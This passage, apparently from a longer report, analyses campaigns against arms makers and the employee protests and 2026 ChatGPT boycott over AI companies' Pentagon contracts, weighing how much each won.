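| Honeywell | Stop making cluster bombs | Blockades, protests at shareholder meetings | 1968–1990, with a break | Honeywell spun off most of its weapons business |
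| General Electric | Stop making nuclear weapons | Boycott by consumers and hospitals | 1986–1993 | GE sold its aerospace division |
| Textron | Stop making cluster bombs | Research in war zones, lobbying, pressure on investors | Late 2000s to 2016 | Textron ended production |
| Elbit Systems | Close its British factories | Break-ins, sabotage | 2020 until a ban in 2025 | Elbit sold a factory; the government banned the group |

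The activists seem to have won four of the five, but in most of these cases the company had other reasons to change.

Dow made napalm, a jellied fuel that sticks to skin as it burns, for American forces in Vietnam. Students blocked its recruiters at dozens of universities, and campaigners urged shoppers to avoid its Saran Wrap food film. Dow's managers answered that a company should supply what an elected government orders, much as defenders of the "any lawful use" clause argue today. Napalm brought in about half a percent of Dow's sales, so the company could easily have given it up. It kept making napalm through three years of protest, until American Electric underbid it in 1969 and supplied the military instead. Dow may have stopped trying to win the contract, but the lost bid alone doesn't prove that.

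The Honeywell Project, which the peace activist Marv Davidov founded in Minneapolis, lasted much longer. Police arrested 577 of its protesters on a single day in 1983. Seven years later Honeywell, best known to the public for thermostats, spun off most of its weapons business as Alliant Techsystems, which went on making munitions. The Cold War was ending, defence budgets were falling, and Honeywell had already tried to sell the business.

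General Electric was more exposed to a boycott because it sold light bulbs and refrigerators to households and scanners to hospitals. INFACT, a campaign group that had earlier organised a boycott of Nestlé over baby formula, asked both groups of customers to buy elsewhere. INFACT's film about GE's nuclear work won an Academy Award in 1992. GE agreed that year to sell its aerospace division to Martin Marietta for about $3 billion, and INFACT called off the boycott in 1993. The boycott gave GE a reason to sell, but so did a shrinking market in which contractors were hurrying to merge.

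### How campaigners reached Textron

The Textron case shows more clearly how activist pressure can affect an arms maker. Textron, which also makes Cessna aircraft, was the last American manufacturer of cluster bombs. These weapons scatter bomblets over a wide area, and some fail to explode until a civilian disturbs them. More than a hundred countries have joined a 2008 treaty banning them, but the United States has not.

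On August 30, 2016, Textron announced that it would stop making cluster bombs by March 2017. It blamed "reduced orders" and a "current political environment" in which official approval was hard to get, according to Abramson and Jensen's *Textron to Halt Cluster Bomb Production*.

Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *United States* reports that the US government had last budgeted money for new cluster munitions in 2007, and that Textron then produced them only for foreign buyers. Saudi Arabia agreed in 2013 to buy 1,300 of them for $641 million, according to a news report on Rep. Ted Lieu's website. Textron told investors in a filing, quoted by Inside Defense, that each foreign sale needed approval from both the executive branch and Congress.

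Activists concentrated on that approval. Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International documented the Saudi-led coalition's use of Textron's cluster munitions in Yemen. On May 27, 2016, the US government blocked further transfers to Saudi Arabia because of concern about their use near civilians, according to *Textron to end the production of cluster munitions*, by the investor campaign Stop Explosive Investments. In June the House of Representatives narrowly rejected a proposal to suspend these transfers by law, voting 216 to 204. Forty Republicans supported the proposal, according to Human Rights Watch's *Statement during Open Society Foundations event* (2016).

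Protest against Textron itself was much smaller. About 30 people, led by a peace group and a Quaker congregation, picketed its plant in Wilmington, Massachusetts (Mills, *Protesters picket Textron in Wilmington over cluster-bomb production*). Campaigners had also spent years urging investors to sell their Textron shares, but the company did not mention investors when it explained its decision.

The campaign probably deserves much of the credit for the blocked sales, and so for part of the fall in orders, but it is harder to credit with the Pentagon's loss of interest nine years earlier. Textron expected charges of $110 million to $140 million from leaving the business, according to Defense Daily's *Textron to take restructuring charge, stop production of Sensor Fuzed Weapon*.

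### Elbit and the ban on Palestine Action

Palestine Action tried to make it hard for Elbit Systems, an Israeli arms maker, to operate in Britain by breaking into factories and smashing equipment. In January 2022 Elbit sold a factory in Oldham that had been attacked repeatedly by the group, which claimed the sale as a victory.

Sabotage works even against a company that doesn't sell to consumers, but it provokes a much stronger response from the state. In June 2025, members of Palestine Action broke into a Royal Air Force base and sprayed paint on two aircraft. The following month, the British government banned the group under the Terrorism Act, which made belonging to it or inviting support for it a crime.

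The ban on Palestine Action still stands, but its legality is undecided. The High Court found it unlawful in February 2026. According to Solicitors Journal's *Court of Appeal overturns Palestine Action proscription ruling*, the judges held that the home secretary had misapplied her own policy, and that the group's terrorist activity was too small in scale to justify restricting free speech and assembly. Five Court of Appeal judges overturned that decision on June 15. The Supreme Court heard a further appeal by Huda Ammori, the group's co-founder, on November 4 and 5 and said it would rule later, according to The Jewish Chronicle's *Supreme Court defers verdict on Palestine Action ban appeal* (2026).

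Ammori's lawyers argue that officials assessed only three of Palestine Action's 385 actions as terrorism. The government replies that serious damage to property can be terrorism even if nobody intends to hurt anyone. The Court of Appeal's ruling directly protects an arms maker. Novara Media's *Palestine Action Ban Ruled Lawful by Court of Appeal* reported that the Lady Chief Justice also gave weight to the rights of "lawful business" such as Elbit.

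The ban on Palestine Action has not ended the controversy. The Supreme Court heard that police had arrested more than 3,000 people since the ban. According to AEJ UK's *Appeal court rules ban on Palestine Action is lawful* (2026), prosecutors have charged more than 700 under the section of the Terrorism Act that covers displays of support, which carries a maximum sentence of six months. Al-Monitor's *Fight over pro-Palestinian group ban heads to UK's highest court* (2026) reports that the ban has failed to quell support for the group. The law can keep people out of a factory, but here it also gave the activists' cause a lot of publicity.

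### What the cases have in common

These campaigns are famous, so they probably make activists look more successful than they usually are. Lockheed Martin, for example, still makes nuclear missiles even though protesters have picketed it for decades.

Dow, Honeywell, GE and Textron all had large civilian businesses, so each could stop making a weapon and still do well, whereas Lockheed would have to give up most of what it does. Elbit, which also depends mainly on military sales, gave up a factory but kept selling arms. This suggests that a defence contract does little to protect a company from activists if the company could manage without it.

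Changing a company was also easier than changing what the military could buy. American Electric, Alliant Techsystems and Martin Marietta took over the work that protesters had opposed. Only Textron's exit left no American producer. The Pentagon now has several AI suppliers, so a campaign that persuaded one to leave would probably have the same limited effect as the campaign against Dow.

### Which companies give in

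Five cases are too few to show what makes a company yield. Brayden King, a sociologist at Northwestern University, studied boycotts of American companies that national newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005. In one sample, 53 of the 144 companies (37%) conceded to the boycotters' demands, according to a summary quoted in NewsOne's *Some Boycotts Are Effective But Not For the Reason You Think*. Other estimates are closer to 25%. Both figures leave out boycotts that the national press ignored, which presumably fail more often.

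*A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (King, 2008) found that companies were more likely to concede to a boycott when it received heavy media coverage, especially if their reputation had recently declined.

King (2011), in *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements*, looked at share prices in 177 cases in which a boycott targeted a company. He used the 239 days before each boycott to estimate how the company's shares normally moved with the market, then compared that with how they moved on the day of the announcement and the day after. If a share that normally matches the market falls 1% while the market rises 1%, its "abnormal return" is minus 2%. He dropped cases in which other important company news came out at the same time.

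Large companies were more vulnerable to falling share prices and bad publicity. Companies with "slack resources", such as spare cash or very little debt, lost less value. Highly admired companies also lost less at first, but boycotts of them attracted more coverage. Demonstrations and celebrity supporters also brought coverage but had no effect on the initial share price. The publicity could still hurt investors later. Kellogg School of Management's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011) reports that a target's share price fell by nearly 1% for each day of national newspaper coverage.

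Customers seem to matter less. Danye Wang, an accounting professor at the University of Iowa, used data on store visits and card payments at more than 500 companies between 2018 and 2020 to study how shoppers responded to boycotts and protests. Tippie College of Business' *Study finds consumers usually ignore attempts to make retailers behave* reports that these efforts rarely succeeded, and that shareholders, suppliers and regulators may have much more power over a company. King has also suggested that companies might now do better to wait, because with so many boycotts, each gets less attention, according to the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research.

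This research supports the idea that a company without a public image is harder for activists to influence, but it doesn't test that directly on arms makers. The most common grievances in King's data were religious (23%), followed by racial discrimination (13%) and the environment (11%).

### Boycotts and political access

Mary-Hunter McDonnell of the Wharton School and Timothy Werner of the University of Texas found that boycotts harm a company's relations with government, which suggests that politicians don't protect companies from activists.

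In *Blacklisted Benefactors*, an early version of their research, McDonnell and Werner (2015) matched 203 boycotted companies with 203 others of similar size and reputation in the same industries. They compared campaign contributions in the quarters before and after each boycott. For example, if the share of donations that politicians returned rose from 1% to 3% for a boycotted company and from 1% to 2% for its match, McDonnell and Werner would attribute only the extra percentage point to the boycott, since something else evidently affected both companies.

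Boycotted companies gave less to politicians, and politicians returned a larger share of the companies' donations. The published version, *Blacklisted Businesses*, adds that these companies were invited to testify in Congress less often and received fewer government contracts. McDonnell told Knowledge at Wharton that refunded donations almost doubled and that the lost contracts were worth roughly $167 million in one quarter.

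McDonnell and Werner attribute the effects to politicians' fear for their own reputations. The effects were larger when a boycott drew more media attention or raised an issue voters already cared about.

Their method matches companies by industry, size and reputation, but this does not separate the effect of a boycott from the effect of the scandal that often prompts it. The scandal alone could drive politicians away. BP would have been an embarrassing donor after its 2010 oil spill even if nobody had called for a boycott.

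The results may also apply less to a company that activists attack for serving the military. The officials who signed the contract wanted the work that protesters object to, so they have little reason to punish the company for it. McDonnell said that the refunds came mainly from Democrats, while Republicans have controlled the White House throughout the recent disputes over military AI.

Companies adjust when they lose access to politicians. Werner told Brooks, in *Q&A*, that boycotted companies shifted towards lobbying, which at the time they had to disclose only every six months and in very general terms. Their chief executives also gave more money personally, as did relatives who shared their surname and address. A boycott can therefore weaken a company's public ties to politicians and make its remaining ties harder for campaigners to see.

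### How exposed are AI developers?

The frontier developers resemble Dow far more than Lockheed in how much they rely on defence revenue. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote in January 2026 that its annualised revenue had passed $20 billion. Its 2025 Pentagon award is capped at $200 million over two years, or an average of $100 million a year.

- The full award: 0.5% of revenue
- The $2 million on record by March 2026: 0.01% of revenue

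The full award would be about as large a part of OpenAI's business as napalm was of Dow's, and a smaller part if OpenAI's revenue has grown since January. The real share could be higher, because the Pentagon has not said what it pays under the classified agreement that OpenAI signed in February. But that agreement would have to bring in about $1 billion a year for the share to reach 5%. OpenAI would need nearly $15 billion a year from the US government to depend on it as heavily as Lockheed does.

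OpenAI would therefore lose more direct revenue from a campaign that cut its other sales by 1% than from giving up the whole award. But the government can do worse than cancel a contract, as it did when it blacklisted Anthropic. Dow could lose a bid without any such punishment. Fear of retaliation may keep an AI developer in military work that it could easily afford to drop, and pressure from activists would have to outweigh that fear as well as the revenue.

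Very few customers of OpenAI, Google, Meta or Anthropic are as tied to their supplier as a defence ministry that has bought a fleet of aircraft. OpenAI has the most exposed consumer brand, because many people pay for ChatGPT themselves and can cancel quickly, as some did during the 2026 boycott. Google and Meta are just as famous, but they get most of their revenue from advertisers, and leaving Google could mean giving up an email address or a phone. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, which have more to lose by changing supplier suddenly, although the blacklisting showed that they also pay attention to the government's view.

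The developers have little financial cushion, at least by King's measure. OpenAI and Anthropic have raised vast sums but have committed to spending even more on computing. OpenAI isn't listed on a stock exchange, so a week of bad headlines can't move a stock market price, but a long fall in subscriptions would worry the lenders financing its data centres.

Secrecy protects AI developers better than it protected Textron. Investigators in Yemen could identify a Textron bomb from its remains. A language model that helps to choose a target on a classified network leaves no such remains, so campaigners may never learn which company's model the military used. They can still obtain contracts and court records, as The Intercept did, but these show how the Pentagon may use a model, not how it has used one.

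The law gives AI developers only ordinary protection. Trespass and sabotage at a data centre are crimes, but the United States has no law for banning a domestic group as Britain banned Palestine Action. In *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), the Supreme Court ruled that the First Amendment protects peaceful political boycotts. A general-purpose chatbot is also a poor fit for the rule that protects contractors from lawsuits over design, because its maker did not design it to the Pentagon's specifications.

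AI companies may differ most from arms makers in their staff. Most people at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not choose a career in weapons, and many joined while their employer still restricted military work. They are expensive to replace, and competitors would readily hire them. xAI is the most likely exception, because it now belongs to SpaceX, whose engineers already launch satellites for the Pentagon.

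## Employee protests against military work since Project Maven

Google employees got the company to give up a Pentagon contract in 2018, but in 2026 it signed a much broader one within about a day of receiving a letter opposing it from more than 600 employees. Employees at Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have won smaller concessions but have had little success against contracts their employers badly wanted.

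### Project Maven

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to pick out objects in drone video. Gizmodo revealed in March 2018 that Google was working on it. Fortune (2018) reported that an internal petition asked Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract and promise that the company would never build "warfare technology". More than 3,000 employees had signed by April. By mid-May, nearly 4,000 had signed and about a dozen employees had resigned. Gizmodo's *Google employees resign in protest against Pentagon contract* (2018) called these the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision.

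Google told its staff that Project Maven was worth "only" $9 million. Leaks then showed that senior executives saw potential for $250 million a year and further defence work, according to The Intercept (2019). On June 1, 2018, the company announced internally that it would not renew the contract. It would keep working on Maven until March 2019, and it did not promise to refuse other military AI contracts, The Intercept (2018) reported. Within days, Google pledged not to build AI for weapons. That autumn it also dropped out of the bidding for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract.

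The protest changed Google's behaviour for years, but it hardly slowed Maven. The Pentagon replaced Google about as easily as it had replaced Dow as a supplier of napalm. Lawfare reports that Google's algorithms supported the project's work in Afghanistan until the contract ended. The Maven team then kept using them while another company maintained the software, until Apple bought that company in early 2020 and stopped the work. Microsoft and Amazon also took on parts of the project, according to Windows Central's *When Google abandoned a Pentagon project in 2018*. Palantir took the lead and in 2022 won a one-year deal worth up to $229 million, BNN Bloomberg (2022) reported.

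### Army headsets and Project Nimbus

Microsoft's management was firmer with protesting employees. In late 2018 the company won a $480 million contract to adapt its HoloLens headset for the US Army. The following February, more than 100 employees signed a letter objecting that they had not joined Microsoft to develop weapons. Chief executive Satya Nadella answered that the company would not withhold technology from institutions that democracies had elected to protect their freedom. In 2021 the Army agreed a production deal worth up to nearly $22 billion over ten years. The headset gave some soldiers headaches and nausea, and in 2025 Microsoft handed the programme to Anduril. The technical problems probably did more than the letter to end Microsoft's role.

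In April 2024, Google fired employees over protests against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon have supplied cloud computing and AI to the Israeli government since 2021. Some employees of both companies had campaigned against the contract from the start because they expected the Israeli military to use the technology against Palestinians. On April 16, protesters held sit-ins at Google offices in New York and California, including the office of the head of its cloud business. Police arrested nine of them. Google fired 28 employees the next day, and the organisers put the eventual total at about 50.

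Google said its Nimbus contract did not involve military work relevant to weapons or intelligence. The Intercept, which has reported on the contract for years, says that Israel's military and main weapons manufacturers receive AI tools through it. Google kept the contract, and Pichai told staff that the office was not a place to fight over disruptive issues or debate politics.

### Microsoft cuts off an Israeli unit

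In August 2025, The Guardian, with the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Israel's military intelligence Unit 8200 was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft employees had protested against its contracts with the Israeli military for more than a year. Some interrupted company events and, that August, occupied the office of its president, Brad Smith. Microsoft fired several of them.

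On September 25, Smith announced that Microsoft had cut off some cloud storage and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. The company's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, and its review had found evidence that supported parts of The Guardian's story. Smith thanked the newspaper but did not credit the protesters. The protesters had kept attention on the issue, but the new reporting probably led to the decision, since an earlier Microsoft review had found no evidence of misuse when it finished in May, after the protests had begun.

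Microsoft kept its other work for the Israeli military. The Guardian's sources said the unit planned to move its data to Amazon's cloud, so the surveillance may have continued there.

### Two companies, one letter

In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to blacklist Anthropic for keeping two limits on military use. Employees at Google and OpenAI responded with an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", which urged their employers to refuse to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight.

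The signers thought the Pentagon was playing the companies off against one another, and that each company might give in because it feared a rival would do so first. "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand", they wrote, as quoted in Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*. The letter had just over 200 names on the evening before Anthropic's deadline. It eventually had nearly 1,000, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

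Executives could learn from the letter what their employees wanted, but not what a rival's management would do. OpenAI signed with the Pentagon the next day.

On March 9, a few hours after Anthropic sued, more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, filed a brief in support. They signed as individuals, and the best known was Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist. *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they argued punishing Anthropic would damage America's "industrial and scientific competitiveness". Their brief opposed the Pentagon with an argument companies had long used against regulation.

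Anthropic later won in one court and lost in another, and there is no good way to tell whether the brief influenced either ruling. The brief did affect Google's negotiations. The New York Times reported that some Pentagon officials were still reluctant to rely on Google in 2026 because it had abandoned Maven after the 2018 protest, and that the brief had added to their worries.

### Google signs anyway

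On April 27, Google employees sent Pichai a letter asking him to refuse all classified work. The first reports listed more than 580 names, and AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) put the total above 600. More than 20 signers were directors or vice presidents. About a third stayed anonymous for fear of retaliation, according to The Next Web's *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*.

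The signers argued that Google cannot see what anyone asks its models to do on classified networks, because those networks have no connection to the public internet. That makes a promise about how the Pentagon will use the models almost impossible to check, so the signers concluded that only a complete refusal would be safe. This objection applies more strongly to Google's contract than to OpenAI's, since OpenAI says it keeps control of its own filters and monitoring.

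News that Google had signed the contract came within about a day. According to the letter's organisers, Google had proposed wording that would prevent domestic mass surveillance and the use of autonomous weapons without proper human control. The final contract says only that the system is not intended for such uses. Google did not announce the deal to its staff, and a DeepMind researcher told Fortune that many still didn't know about it a week later. By then the letter had around 1,000 signatures.

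### How many people signed?

Alphabet, Google's parent company, has nearly 200,000 employees and OpenAI has fewer than 10,000, according to Axios. Alphabet had about 85,000 in spring 2018.

| Protest | Signatures | Share of workforce |
|---|---|---|
| Maven petition, 2018 | Nearly 4,000 | 4.7% |
| "We Will Not Be Divided", Google staff | About 800 | 0.4% |
| "We Will Not Be Divided", OpenAI staff | About 100 | More than 1% |
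| Letter against classified work, 2026 | About 1,000 | 0.5% |
| Google petition on layoffs, July 2026 | Over 4,500 | 2.3% |

The share of the workforce that signed the Maven petition was more than nine times the share that signed the letter against classified work. The comparison is a little unfair to the 2026 protesters, because the Maven petition circulated for weeks before Google made its decision. Most Alphabet employees also don't work on AI, and support was stronger among those who do. About 250 people in DeepMind and Google's research division signed a separate petition to Dean within a day or two.

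The layoff petition described in TechSpot's *Over 4,500 Google workers demand layoff protections* (2026) is more awkward for the protest organisers. It shows that thousands of Google employees will still sign a demand that management dislikes, but far fewer did so over military work.

Employees also find it easier to sign a letter when their chief executive agrees with it. Many Anthropic employees signed the July 2026 letter on pacing AI development, and so did Amodei.

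### Resignations and the search for one indispensable person

Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned in March over its Pentagon deal. She said that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation "are lines that deserved more deliberation than they got".

In *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026), Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, writes that he did not expect Google to care if a hundred engineers like him quit. He thought a few people were so hard to replace that the company would change course to keep them, and that Dean's threat to leave might be enough by itself. He avoided relying on a larger group because Google could break it up by offering some members retention bonuses.

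Turner organised the internal petition to show Dean that colleagues would back him, and wrote a 25-page proposal that Google could offer the Pentagon. The proposal would have required human control over each use of force and banned using AI to profile people in bulk. A seven-person body of senior staff would have reviewed contracts, and employees would have received yearly reports on any cases where management overruled it. Dean did not take up the idea of leading that body. Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, told Turner to send the proposal to two senior policy staff, but Google signed with the Pentagon before they had given Turner an assessment. Turner then resigned.

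Turner believes that Dean could have stopped the deal and that he never threatened to leave. Both are guesses, because Turner doesn't know everything Dean said to Pichai. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reports that Dean did leave in August, to start a company in which Google will invest. Google evidently thought it could manage without him. But a friendly departure does much less damage than a public resignation over killer robots, so Turner's theory remains untested.

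Hassabis has defended closer work with governments by saying that the world has become more dangerous and that "we can't take for granted anymore democratic values are going to win out". Turner replies that Google could accept this and still choose which military uses to supply. Turner's argument is stronger, because even if democracies need help, it does not follow that they need Google's help without enforceable limits.

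Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer in London who had worked on electricity grids, resigned in October over Google's contracts with the US and Israeli militaries. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she had stopped working the day after the Pentagon deal became public, using sick leave and holiday. Neither her resignation nor Turner's changed the contract.

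### Why Google could afford to say no

*Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) gives several explanations from current and former staff, including layoffs. Laura Nolan, an engineer who left Google over Maven, told Fortune that cost-cutting had weakened employees across the industry and made it harder for them to organise. This is plausible for Google as a whole, but less so for DeepMind, which employees say has had no layoffs in years. Fear for their jobs also did not stop 4,500 people from signing the layoff petition.

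Laura Nolan also said that after Maven, Google closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. That must slow organisers down, and some employees never heard about the April letter. But Turner still found supporters by posting in a DeepMind discussion channel and writing privately to people who reacted with a heart. The closures probably delayed the protesters more than they reduced support, but the protesters had little time. In 2018 they knew that the Maven contract would come up for renewal, whereas in 2026 they had no such date to work towards and Google didn't tell them when it was about to sign.

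Google could answer the protests by pointing to its rivals. OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms, so one company's refusal would have deprived the Pentagon of very little. Google spokeswoman Jenn Crider said in April that the company was proud to belong to "a broad consortium" of AI and cloud companies supporting national security. But Google gave up the Maven work even though other companies were also willing to do it in 2018.

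The threat of government retaliation was new. In 2018 Google risked losing a small contract and the chance of bigger ones. By April 2026 it had seen the Pentagon blacklist Anthropic and threaten that company's sales to other businesses. Google had more to lose, because it held large government contracts and faced government antitrust cases. It first proposed firmer limits and then accepted weak ones, which suggests that it gave way under pressure from the government or from competition.

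Much of the change happened before Trump returned to office, so fear of his administration cannot explain all of it. Google won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract in December 2022 and fired the Nimbus protesters in April 2024, both while Biden was president. By then, management had decided to pursue defence work even if it made staff unhappy. That decision probably explains most of the employees' loss of influence. The threat of retaliation from the Trump administration better explains why Google accepted such weak terms.

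### The DeepMind union drive

In May 2026, DeepMind employees in London asked Google to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite, as their representatives. They want Google to end its US and Israeli military contracts and restore its pledge on weapons and surveillance. They also want independent ethics oversight and a personal right to refuse projects on moral grounds.

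The CWU said that 98% of its members at DeepMind supported the bid. Nolan (2026) notes in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* that the union did not say how many members voted and that other staff had no vote, so the figure is weak evidence of support across the whole office. Later that month Google refused voluntary recognition but agreed to talks through a public mediation body, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). The talks went badly, and employees complained that senior executives would not engage seriously with the idea of a union, as Khalili (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind Unionization Talks Are Off to a Rocky Start*.

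On November 12 the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the British body that settles disputes over union recognition. They asked it to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), a summary of a WIRED report. Google would have to respect the ballot's result. The vote had not taken place by December 1. It would cover about 1,200 people, according to Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026), an article sympathetic to the union.

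Winning the ballot might not give the employees much influence over military contracts. Google argues that they could bargain only over matters such as hours and holiday pay, and British law largely supports this. When the committee imposes recognition, the employer has to negotiate only over pay, hours and holidays, unless it agrees to include other topics. The union has a better chance of winning a right to refuse certain projects than the cancellation of a Pentagon contract, because that right is easier to present as a working condition.

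The employees' real power would come from being hard to replace. The CWU has talked about "research strikes", in which staff would stop working on products such as Gemini, Google's main AI model. Liguori told Steinhorn that AI companies could not withstand strikes, but that the staff were not close to striking.

The campaign has already affected another part of their contracts, the non-disparagement clause. When Liguori resigned, she published her employment agreement, which barred researchers for life from disparaging DeepMind. In *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, Wilkins (2026) reported growing frustration among staff over such restrictions. Steinhorn says the company is now looking to amend them, including for people who have already signed.

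### Which protests won something

Companies made real concessions after four protests. Google let the Maven contract lapse, Microsoft cut off some services to the Israeli unit, OpenAI tightened its contract's wording on surveillance within days of signing, and DeepMind began to reconsider its non-disparagement clause. Protests against the Army headset, Nimbus and Google's classified deal won nothing comparable.

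When a protest succeeded, the company could make a specific concession and still keep the customer or employees it wanted. Microsoft went on working for the Israeli military, and OpenAI went on working for the Pentagon. Even in 2018, Google refused to rule out other defence contracts. The failed protests asked for more, since a company could satisfy them only by abandoning a large contract.

Publicity helped in each case. Reporters exposed Google's part in Maven and the Israeli unit's storage of Palestinian phone calls, OpenAI's deal was front-page news, and Liguori made her own contract public. Microsoft also had a written rule against what the unit was doing, so it could enforce its terms without conceding the protesters' other points. Google's employees had lost a similar rule in February 2025, when the company deleted its pledge on weapons.

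The letter with more signatures did not win more concessions. About 100 OpenAI employees signed "We Will Not Be Divided", and the company amended its deal, while around 1,000 people at Google signed the letter against classified work and won no change. But OpenAI was also losing customers, and Altman admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy".

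## The 2026 boycott of ChatGPT

OpenAI was under pressure from customers as well as staff when it amended its Pentagon contract in March 2026. The boycott of ChatGPT is the clearest case so far of consumers turning against an AI company over its work for the government. It probably helped change the contract, but there is little sign that it cost OpenAI much money.

### A campaign about donations

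The boycott campaign, QuitGPT, started in January 2026, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*, so it predates the Pentagon deal. The organisers were angry about political donations. TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump.

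On its website, QuitGPT gave tactical reasons for choosing ChatGPT. It was the biggest chatbot but was losing market share, its users were mostly young and progressive, and OpenAI was losing far more money than it earned. The organisers hoped that punishing one company would make other chief executives wary of supporting Trump or helping ICE, the immigration enforcement agency.

The Pentagon deal of February 27 brought the campaign a much larger audience. QuitGPT's Instagram account gained about 10,000 followers, by its operator's count, and a Reddit post urging people to cancel and delete ChatGPT received 30,000 upvotes, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga*. The campaign also held a rally outside OpenAI's headquarters.

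The organisers set out their demands in *Raving Against the Machine*, an interview with Psst.org, a nonprofit that helps technology workers disclose information safely. They wanted OpenAI's executives to stop donating to Trump and to the industry's super PACs. They also wanted the company to bar anyone from using its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons. OpenAI said its contract already ruled out both uses, so the disagreement there was mainly about whether the contract would prevent them.

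### How many people took part?

According to Farrant's *'Cancel ChatGPT'* (2026), QuitGPT claimed 1.5 million participants on March 2. It claimed 2.5 million later that week and four million on its website by June. These are the campaign's own figures. The total included people who had pledged to stop using ChatGPT or had shared news of the boycott, according to FOX 13 News' *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*. Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* quotes the website as basing its number on signatures, "share counts on social media" and app usage data, so a person who shared a post but never had a ChatGPT account might count as a participant. Even if all 2.5 million had quit, they would have been about 0.3% of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users.

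The number of cancelled subscriptions would be more useful, but the published figures conflict. MediaPost's *#QuitGPT Is A Real Protest* reported in March that the website claimed 1.5 million cancellations. In the Psst.org interview, the organisers estimated just over 200,000. The lower estimate is easier to believe because the organisers had an incentive to give a high one, but Psst.org did not verify it. The organisers also said the cancellations had reduced OpenAI's market value by $1.5 billion, although the company had no publicly traded shares.

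If 200,000 people had each been paying $20 a month, OpenAI lost $48 million a year, or about 0.24% of the $20 billion in annualised revenue it reported in January. With 1.5 million cancellations, the loss would be 1.8% of that revenue. OpenAI lost no subscription fees when free users left, but it had begun to put advertising in ChatGPT, so it had some reason to want them back.

Large customers could matter more than individual subscribers. The organisers said a supporter at the University of Edinburgh had collected 500 signatures asking the university to cancel a contract worth more than $1 million a year. About 4,200 subscriptions at $20 a month would bring in $1 million a year.

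### A 295% rise in uninstalls

The most widely quoted figure about the boycott comes from Sensor Tower, a company that estimates app use. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reported that American uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295% on Saturday, February 28, from the day before.

The 295% figure is the increase in the daily rate at which people deleted ChatGPT, not the share of users it lost. Its importance depends on how many people normally delete the app, which Lee does not say. If 100,000 of an app's 100 million users, or 0.1%, delete it on a normal day, a 295% increase would bring that to 395,000, or about 0.4%.

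- Uninstalls after a 295% rise: 395,000
- Extra uninstalls: 295,000
- Extra loss: about 0.3% of users

If only 10,000 people normally deleted the app each day, the same 295% rise would mean an extra loss of 0.03%.

A single day can also be unusual. Over the four days from February 28 to March 3, average daily uninstalls were 200% higher than in the previous 30 days. In the first example, that would mean 200,000 extra uninstalls a day, or 0.8% of users over the four days. Some people who deleted the app may have kept using the website, and deleting the app does not cancel a subscription.

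Sensor Tower's other figures suggest a burst of anger with a modest effect on use. American downloads of ChatGPT fell 13% on Saturday and another 5% on Sunday. One-star reviews rose 775% on Saturday. The number of Americans using the app each day fell 13% on Saturday but was soon only 2% lower than a week earlier. Visits to ChatGPT's website were down 17%, but Lee was comparing a Sunday with the previous Monday, and people may simply use ChatGPT less at weekends.

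Claude's American downloads rose 37% on Friday and 51% on Saturday, when Claude became the most downloaded free iPhone app. On March 2 it had more American downloads than ChatGPT for the first time, though it had started with a mobile audience about one-sixtieth the size of ChatGPT's. Much of Friday's rise came before OpenAI announced its Pentagon deal that night, so many of Claude's new users were probably rewarding Anthropic for refusing the Pentagon rather than punishing OpenAI for accepting.

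### What Altman conceded

On Monday, March 2, Altman told employees that OpenAI "shouldn't have rushed" to announce the deal on Friday. He said the company had meant to calm the dispute, but "it just looked opportunistic and sloppy". He was apologising for the timing and presentation, and did not say that OpenAI should have refused the contract.

By then, Altman had asked Emil Michael at the Pentagon to rework the contract, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The table compares the original terms with the amendment OpenAI published.

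| Subject | Original contract | After the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance of Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring" of their private information | No intentional domestic surveillance |
| Personal data bought from companies | Not mentioned | Use for deliberate surveillance of Americans prohibited |
| Pentagon intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA) | Not excluded | Excluded unless they make a new agreement |
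| Autonomous weapons | Human control only where law or policy requires it | Unchanged |

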